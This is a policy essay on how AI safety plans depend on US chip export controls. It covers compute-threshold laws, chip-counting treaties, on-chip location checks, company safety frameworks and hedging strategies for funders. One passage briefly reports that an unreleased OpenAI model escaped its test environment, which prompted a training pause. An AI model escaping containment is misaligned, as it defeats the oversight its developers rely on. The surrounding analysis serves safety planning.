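The ratings and some of the durations are judgements. Readers can compare the plans by asking what would happen to each if the relevant controls were loosened in December 2028, two years from now.

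### Using a lead to buy time

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they close the gaps in the chip controls and stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. That lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. If the controls loosen, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind. Companies would then be tempted to skip safety work, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

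*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they provide for making AI systems safe. Plan A provides about ten years through international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C uses the leading company's lead over its competitors, which might be two to nine months. Plan D assumes that even the leading company gives safety little support.

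Plan B and Anthropic's plan depend most on export controls. If the controls were loosened in December 2028, new chips could reach China within weeks. Developers there would still need months to install them and train a model, so the US lead might start to shrink in the second half of 2029, while Anthropic's plan would still depend on that lead. Tightening the controls again would slow further growth in China's computing power, but wouldn't remove the chips already delivered or undo the training.

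CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the leading American models, and could probably gather that many in the near term. On this view, the controls start to matter most around 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips, so loosening them in late 2028 would come just before they had their greatest effect. So far, though, China seems to have found it harder to concentrate chips than CSIS expected, since even Huawei's Horinger campus is far smaller than the largest American site.

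Even a secure national lead doesn't give any one company time to be careful. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of another American company and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses for safety work, its American competitor passes it after two months. Export controls helped create the twelve-month lead, but the company can't use the other ten months unless a rule or agreement also makes its American competitor wait.

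Anthropic's plan has this gap. *2028* recommends tighter US chip controls, action against copying from American models, and more exports of American AI. None of these would require American developers to use a lead over China to improve safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that export controls and transparency laws "are not enough" and proposes that outside testers check every model above a compute threshold. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. These rules would bind American developers whatever happened to chip sales, and would make a lead over China much more useful.

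### Legal duties above a training threshold

Several laws already use a compute threshold. The threshold is based on the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, because this is easier to measure in advance than the model's abilities.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
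| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

California and New York reserve some duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

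These laws assume that the most dangerous models will come from developers who use a great deal of computing power and whom the government can reach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the American versions as a suitable start for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

Loosening the chip export controls wouldn't change any of these duties, but it could weaken them indirectly if a closer race with China led legislators to relax the rules for their own companies. The greater danger is that Congress overrides the state laws or state legislators repeal them. Developers could then stop reporting immediately. Even if a later law restored the duties, nobody could recall a dangerous model published in the meantime.

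Better algorithms also weaken these thresholds, as they do limits on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year, well below the thresholds in California and New York. After a little over two years, the same capability would also fall below the European threshold. The laws would still cover the newest and largest models, but not the models that smaller companies later train to the same abilities.

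### Agreements that count chips

*An International Agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². The ban would cover models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below all three thresholds in existing law. The treaty might need to last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

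Export controls play only a supporting role in this plan, mainly to keep chips from countries that refuse to join. The treaty depends on finding existing chips, tracking new ones and checking how their owners use them. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips.

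Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of such an agreement to become unworkable as dangerous training needs less computing power. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

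An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but 10,000 would need only 28 hours. A hidden site just small enough to escape satellites could therefore break the treaty's central rule in just over a day. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity use and informants to find it.

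If the United States loosened its export controls in 2028, before any treaty existed, inspectors would have more chips to find. According to the proposal, "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", so a large increase in monitored chips wouldn't make up for the hidden ones. Legal sales to known Chinese data centres would do less damage than the same number of smuggled chips, because officials would have a record of where the legal chips went.

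A collapse of the treaty itself after two years would be far worse. Members would still have their data centres and could resume large training runs almost at once. The proposal leaves the data centres in place despite this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Renewing the treaty later might not restore the earlier protection, because a developer might already have trained a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control who could run it. Running a model takes fewer chips than training one, so this would require more intrusive checks.

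### Nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, and even trusted companies would have to report every chip they resell or move. The aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, rather than to preserve an American monopoly over China.

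The strategy relies on deterrence between the superpowers. Each side could sabotage the other's most threatening AI project, for example by hacking a data centre's cooling system, so neither could expect to race safely towards dominance. This part of the plan doesn't depend on China staying short of chips.

More H200 sales to China in 2028 would therefore do this plan limited harm if Chinese officials kept track of the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think China might track them out of self-interest, much as the United States and Russia wanted to secure loose uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ending licensing everywhere would do much more damage. Smugglers' front companies could buy chips openly within weeks, and officials who restored the rules a year later would have no record of where those chips had gone.

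*Superintelligence Strategy* also assumes that satellites can easily reveal undeclared data centres. Judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit, this seems true of large sites, but not necessarily of the small ones a terrorist group might use. A group that ran a published model instead of training its own would need even fewer chips. The strategy therefore adds safeguards on public AI services and protection against the theft or release of dangerous models. Both would still help if chip tracking failed.

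### Safeguards built into chips

Some proposals put part of the control inside the chip. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless the key has been stolen. Several servers can narrow the area, and *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an expected accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres.

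Chips could also be designed to connect only to other chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence. These features would go further than the Chip Security Act.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's location-check requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

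Even a workable system might have little effect by the end of 2028. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version gives officials up to a year to start requiring safeguards. Officials could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and an owner who knew the inspection date could move smuggled chips beforehand. If the Act passed this month and officials took the full year, a repeal in December 2028 would leave only one year of exports with the safeguards. Assuming steady exports and a five-year service life, those chips would be about a fifth of the exported chips in use.

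Those chips might still be able to report their location, but nobody would be required to check it. A later law could require the checks again, but the unprotected chips sold in the meantime would remain in use. Software updates could add safeguards to some of them, though their owners could refuse to install the updates.

Location checks also need a rule about where chips may go. If the United States allows a chip to be sold to China, finding it there doesn't reveal a violation. Because the Act covers exported chips, its location checks wouldn't show what American developers were doing with theirs.

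### Why a short lapse has lasting effects

Export controls limit the flow of new chips into a country, but what its developers can do depends on all the chips they have in use. A government can stop the flow within a day, but the existing stock shrinks only as old chips wear out or their owners replace them.

Suppose a rival obtains 1 million chips at the start of each year despite the controls, and each chip works for exactly five years. Its stock stays at 5 million, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for China today. At the start of the third year, the controls lapse and the rival buys an extra 2 million chips. The government restores the controls a year later.

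| Year | Controls | New chips | Retired chips | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In force | 1 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 2 | In force | 1 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 3 | Lapsed | 3 million | 1 million | 7 million |
| 4 | Restored | 1 million | 1 million | 7 million |
| 5 | In force | 1 million | 1 million | 7 million |
| 6 | In force | 1 million | 1 million | 7 million |
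| 7 | In force | 1 million | 1 million | 7 million |
| 8 | In force | 1 million | 3 million | 5 million |

The one-year lapse raises the rival's computing power by 40 percent for five years. For a plan that covers years 1 to 5, the lapse adds 6 million chip-years (2 million extra chips for three years). If the government had never restored the controls and the rival had kept buying 2 million extra chips a year, the total would have been 12 million (2 + 4 + 6). Restoring the controls after a year therefore prevents only half of the extra computing power during the plan.

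The result depends on the assumed service life. If chips last three years, the starting stock is 3 million and the lapse raises it by two-thirds, but only for three years. A lapse also matters less if the rival's other supplies are growing. If its stock without the lapse would have been 5 million chips in year 3 and doubled every year after that, the extra chips would add 40 percent in year 3 but only 10 percent in year 5.

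CSIS expected China to have roughly 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. That estimate includes 790,000 A800s and H800s (17 percent), the weaker Nvidia chips that BIS banned in October 2023.

A lapse in controls on chipmaking machines is harder to undo than a lapse in controls on chips, because each machine sold can produce new chips for years. Rented computing power is easier to cut off, since the customer has no chips to keep when the contract ends. Chips that need regular licence renewals would fall in between. A government could disable them later if it had required the renewal feature before the sale and nobody had found a way around it. In every case, the customer keeps any model it trained during the lapse.

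### Should safety plans rely on export controls at all?

One objection to safety plans that rely on export controls is that the planners usually can't keep the controls in place. A president can trade them away for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Critics also doubt how much the controls achieve. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as evidence that China can build capable coding models with only domestic chips.

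A more basic objection is that a large lead could itself be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and would sabotage a rival that seemed close to gaining a large lead. If so, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure might provoke sabotage instead of providing time for safety work. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Neither prediction has been tested, but technology controls don't rule out cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 while the CoCom embargo was in force.

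The usual reply is that temporary controls still gain useful time. A chip that a rival couldn't buy in 2027 is also missing from its stock in 2028 and 2029, and when the controls end, the rival can't make up the difference at once unless chipmakers have enough spare capacity. Fewer chips in unknown hands would also make a later treaty easier to verify. Amodei describes export controls as one of several policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep stronger measures possible until governments are ready to adopt them.

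The value of a delay depends on how people use it. *An International Agreement* estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It says that a five-year international pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be long enough to solve the technical problems. A few extra months could be enough to repair important software or test a new model thoroughly, but would do little for a plan that needs ten years of safety research. American developers might also use those months to compete with one another unless domestic rules gave them a reason to slow down.

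## How AI developers and safety strategists can hedge

### The break-even probability

Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget and two plans for reducing AI risk over the next five years. The lead plan funds safety research that will help only if Chinese developers are still short of chips, because otherwise American developers won't wait for the results. It has a 60 percent chance of success if the chip controls still work and no chance if they don't. The resilience plan funds repairs to important software and has a 30 percent chance of success either way.

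The lead plan's chance of success is 60 percent times the probability that the controls last, so it equals the resilience plan's 30 percent when that probability is 50 percent. At the estimated 44 percent, the lead plan's chance is about 26 percent, which makes the resilience plan slightly better.

That ranking is fragile. If the lead plan had even a 10 percent chance of success without the controls, the break-even probability would fall to (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 40 percent, and the lead plan would be the better choice. The 44 percent estimate has a range of 20 to 65 percent, which is too wide to decide a choice this close.

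The foundation could also split its money between the plans. The first half of a budget usually achieves more than the second, because funders pick the best projects first. Suppose that with half the money, each plan has 70 percent of the chance of success it would have with full funding, which is 42 percent for the lead plan and 21 percent for the resilience plan. If one success is enough and the plans succeed or fail independently, the split has a 54 percent chance of success while the controls work (1 − 0.58 × 0.79) and a 21 percent chance if they fail.

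| Strategy | Controls last | Controls fail | Overall, if 44% likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead plan only | 60% | 0% | 26% |
| Resilience plan only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Half on each | 54% | 21% | 36% |

With these numbers, the split beats both plans if the controls have a 27 to 78 percent chance of lasting, which covers most of the estimated range.

Splitting the budget works badly if a plan needs most of the money to achieve anything. If half the budget gave each plan only half its full-budget chance of success, the split would have a 26 percent chance of success, about the same as the lead plan and worse than the resilience plan.

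### Planning without agreed probabilities

People who disagree about the 44 percent can still agree on a plan. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the research institute RAND, is a method for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it to handle them better, and test it again.

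Planners can compare the options by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. In the table above, the largest regret is 30 points for both the lead plan, if the controls fail, and the resilience plan, if they last. The split's largest regret is 9 points, so a cautious planner would choose it without estimating how likely the controls are to last.

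Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute Deltares developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for problems such as flood defence. Planners don't know how fast the sea will rise, so they choose a measure that works for now and prepare the next one in advance. They also decide what to monitor (signposts) and the values at which they will act (triggers).

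The table below applies this to the chip controls. The triggers are illustrative judgements.

| Signpost | December 2026 | Trigger | Action prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips reaching China under licence | Nvidia has stopped shipping them | 500,000 in a year | Move staff from work that needs a lead to defensive work |
| Limit on computing power rented to Chinese companies | 12,000,000 TPP | BIS doubles or suspends it | Give allied governments a draft rule of their own |
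| Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 240,000 a year | 1 million a year | Stop starting projects that need a Chinese chip shortage |
| Lag between the best American and Chinese models | About 6.5 months | 4 months | Shorten the deadlines for software repairs |

The lag between models is the most direct measure, but it changes last because developers need months to train a new model on new chips. A funder who tracked only the lag might act half a year later than one who tracked chip shipments.

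Announcements come even earlier but are less reliable. The H20 licence requirement was short-lived, and Beijing blocked the H200s. An announcement should therefore prompt only small steps that a funder can undo, such as delaying a new grant. Decisions to move staff should wait for actual shipments. A trigger can also justify more funding for the lead plan. If Congress fixes chip thresholds in law, a funder could put more money into that plan until BIS regains the power to change them.

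### Safety measures that don't need a lead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

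A safety case can easily depend on an unstated assumption about rivals. A developer might argue that a model is safe because staff will test it for six months before release, which is true only if competition doesn't push managers to release it sooner. To find such assumptions, reviewers could reread the argument as if a competitor had released an equally good model that morning. Any step that no longer holds needs a replacement, such as a faster test or tighter limits on the model until the slower tests are complete.

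Protecting model weights is useful whether or not the controls last. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without needing the chips that trained it, so theft can defeat a chip control even if officials enforce it perfectly. Theft may become more tempting while the controls work, because a developer short of chips gains more from a stolen model.

RAND rates the security of model weights on a five-level scale, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly that level for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. The company has planned ambitious security projects, but doesn't promise to meet the industry recommendations if other developers won't. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to the commentary *Google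 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Safeguards also need funding that continues if a developer loses its lead. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead. If a developer's computing power doubled every year and all its work carried that overhead, the developer would be delayed by about three months. A company six months ahead can absorb this delay, but one that has just lost its lead will be tempted to switch the monitoring off. Managers could set the monitoring budget as a share of each training run before the run starts, and let only the board reduce it.

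Developers have accepted sacrifices like these in 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable model, which hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). American developers were ahead of Chinese ones throughout, so these pauses are weak evidence of what American developers would do without a lead.

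### What company policies say about competitors catching up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow for the behaviour of competitors in their safety policies, but in different ways.

| Developer | Situation | What the developer must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a significant lead with a highly capable model | Must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
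| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Must match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little risk |

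Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or one that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Neither of its two duties to delay applies if a competitor catches up and has weak safeguards. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it. Loosening the chip controls could easily lift both duties, since one competitor that catches up with weak safeguards is enough.

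OpenAI introduced its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and attaches four conditions to it. The company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. But the company still applied it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

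The allowance in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to releasing models that people might misuse. The corresponding test for models that could automate AI research covers the model's own tendencies and how well the safeguards work, and does not mention other public models. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker weight security than it recommends if it matches what others apply to similar models. It argues that some safeguards reduce society's risk only if all relevant developers adopt them.

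That argument is reasonable, since one careful company can't stop an attacker from using a careless company's model. But it means several protections could fail together. If the United States loosened the chip controls and Chinese developers caught up while using weaker safeguards, American developers would have grounds to relax their own at about the same time. A planner who counted company safeguards as a backup for chip controls would overestimate the protection.

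Developers could reduce this risk by separating the measures they will keep regardless of competitors from those that depend on a lead. For example, a company could promise to always keep its security for model weights, its monitoring and its outside testing before release, while reserving the right to cut a voluntary six-month delay to one month. The company would also need to specify what evidence would show that a competitor has caught up, who would judge that evidence, and how soon it would tell the public about the change.

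Shared rules would help more, because they would make caution less of a disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose common safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. They argue that the standards would keep cautious companies from losing out. However, 凤凰网 notes that they didn't explain how to enforce the limits.

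### Using the delay before capabilities spread

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to prepare rather than try to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach forever.

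Toner compares AI to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls avoided this problem but still required, among other things, an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

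Restricting access can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. Suppose a new capability reaches attackers 6.5 months after the first developer builds it, and looser chip controls would cut that to 3 months. If tests could predict the capability 4 months before anyone built it, defenders would have 7 months to prepare even with the looser controls. Good forecasting could therefore make up for the lost delay, at least for defensive work.

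For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and getting new AI-based defences into common software before attackers have the same abilities. For biological threats, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers all of these as a non-expert's sketches. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar "defender's window" in cybersecurity and calls for urgent work on old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

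Resilience involves more than using the time a delay provides. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as developers multiply. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

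Organisations can also become less resilient as they adopt AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. A power company that installs AI-based defences against hackers may still need a way to run its network when its AI systems fail.

Resilience is a limited hedge. Toner acknowledges that progress could be too fast for defenders, especially if several threats arrive within a few years, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Funders who worry mainly about loss of control should therefore spend more on oversight of developers and agreements between governments.

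### Oversight and agreements

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can examine a training run regardless of which chips it uses or how far ahead the company is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

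Companies can also help their staff notice and report problems. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to accept anonymous reports that it has broken its policy. Neither measure depends on a lead over China, though a company in a close race might be slower to act on a warning.

The Chatham House article *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, so that anyone who evades one still faces the others. It proposes adding limits on training, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask models to do. These layers would be less likely to fail together if different governments ran them. But American and Chinese companies own most AI infrastructure, so the controls would still depend on the US and Chinese governments.

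None of this would bind a Chinese developer, so early agreements with China are worth pursuing while the chip controls still work. Amodei supports safety cooperation with China and "holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful whichever country is ahead: if Chinese developers caught up, both governments would have more dangerous systems to warn each other about, and officials who already knew their counterparts could negotiate faster.

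More ambitious agreements would take years to negotiate, so a funder who waited for the controls to fail would start too late. Researchers can work now on ways to check compliance without revealing much about a company's models. They can also draft limited agreements that both governments might want regardless of which country leads in AI, such as one to keep dangerous biological capabilities out of public models.

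### Making the controls last longer

Assumption-based planning, an older RAND method that James Dewar and colleagues developed for the US Army, separates hedging actions, which prepare for the failure of an assumption, from shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. Someone whose plan depends on chip controls can do both.

The more a plan depends on the controls, the more it gains from shaping. If the chance that the controls last rose from 44 to 54 percent, the lead plan would gain 6 percentage points, the split about 3, and the resilience plan nothing.

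Enforcement is probably the cheapest place to start. If the controls worked better, the 44 percent would rise to 59, which would add 9 points to the lead plan. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require ten extra staff, who would cost $12 million through 2031. Those ten people wouldn't produce the whole improvement, but a plan worth hundreds of millions of dollars could justify spending much more.

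Allied governments could adopt their own versions of the controls, which wouldn't automatically end if Washington dropped its own. This would work best for chipmaking machines, since the Netherlands and Japan make many of them, and less well for chips that American companies design. According to Chatham House, US partners need a consistent position to follow, but recent American policy has been "inconsistent and mercurial". An ally that makes sacrifices to copy an American rule will be reluctant to do so again if the United States then drops it.

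Scheduled updates could keep thresholds from becoming obviously outdated, but they can also lead to looser controls, as the six-monthly reviews of the supercomputer limits seem to have done. A safer schedule would let officials lower thresholds as well as raise them, require evidence before any increase that China can already get the chips in question, and keep the old limit if officials miss the deadline. Congress could write these conditions into law, which might add some years of protection, as it did for satellites.

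### Objections to hedging

Hedging may signal that the controls are expendable. A president looking for something to trade could point to safety groups that are already preparing for the controls to end. Some critics of strict controls do cite resilience as a reason the controls matter less. The International Center for Law and Economics argues that whether adversaries can ever get computing power matters less as models spread, and that hardening the systems people use is more important.

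In the example above, hedging would be a mistake only if the signal were very strong. Even if hedging cut the chance that the controls last from 44 percent to 17 percent, the split would still do slightly better than the lead plan alone at 44 percent. However, this comparison leaves out the harm to other people's plans that also need the controls. Funders can limit the signal by supporting the controls publicly and pointing out that resilience is useful whether or not the controls last.

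Another objection is that hedging divides scarce effort. This is a serious problem for a small organisation whose experts already work on export controls, because halving the team may cut its results by much more than half. The field as a whole can still hedge if different organisations specialise. Many of the measures also need different people. For example, an engineer who repairs hospital software would probably not have drafted chip rules otherwise.

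Developers might also use hedging to excuse weaker commitments. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning many of its earlier promises because competitors might not keep similar ones. Others may follow a weaker policy, because company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

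Anthropic replies that stopping alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, and its recent conduct partly supports this. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of its new advanced models, although nine months earlier it had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. The objection Anthropic is answering is therefore persuasive against clauses that only permit weaker safeguards, but much less so against clauses that also set a minimum the company must keep.

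### Hedges worth making at almost any probability

A hedge that helps only after a reversal is worthwhile if the chance of reversal is greater than the hedge's cost divided by what it would save. For example, preparations that cost $1 million and would save $10 million if the controls fail are worthwhile when failure is more than 10 percent likely. Even the optimistic end of the five-year range implies a 35 percent chance of failure, so cheap preparations such as agreed triggers and drafted policies are easily worthwhile.

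Some measures would be worthwhile even if everyone knew how long the controls would last.

| Measure | Use if the controls last | Use if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Stops rivals from getting round the chip shortage by theft | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and other states |
| Repairing critical software | Reduces harm from attackers who already have strong models | Reduces harm as more attackers get them |
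| Forecasting dangerous capabilities | Shows how to use the lead | Replaces some of the lost delay |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Checks whether developers use the lead for safety | Checks developers who are under more pressure |
| A US–China incident hotline | Reduces the chance of a misunderstanding | Gives both governments a channel they already know |

Larger commitments do depend on how likely the controls are to last. A funder who puts the chance at 80 percent should spend most of its money on using the lead, while one who puts it at 20 percent should spend most of it on resilience. Both would still want the measures in the table, and could start them before the subsidiaries rule is due to return on 10 January 2027.
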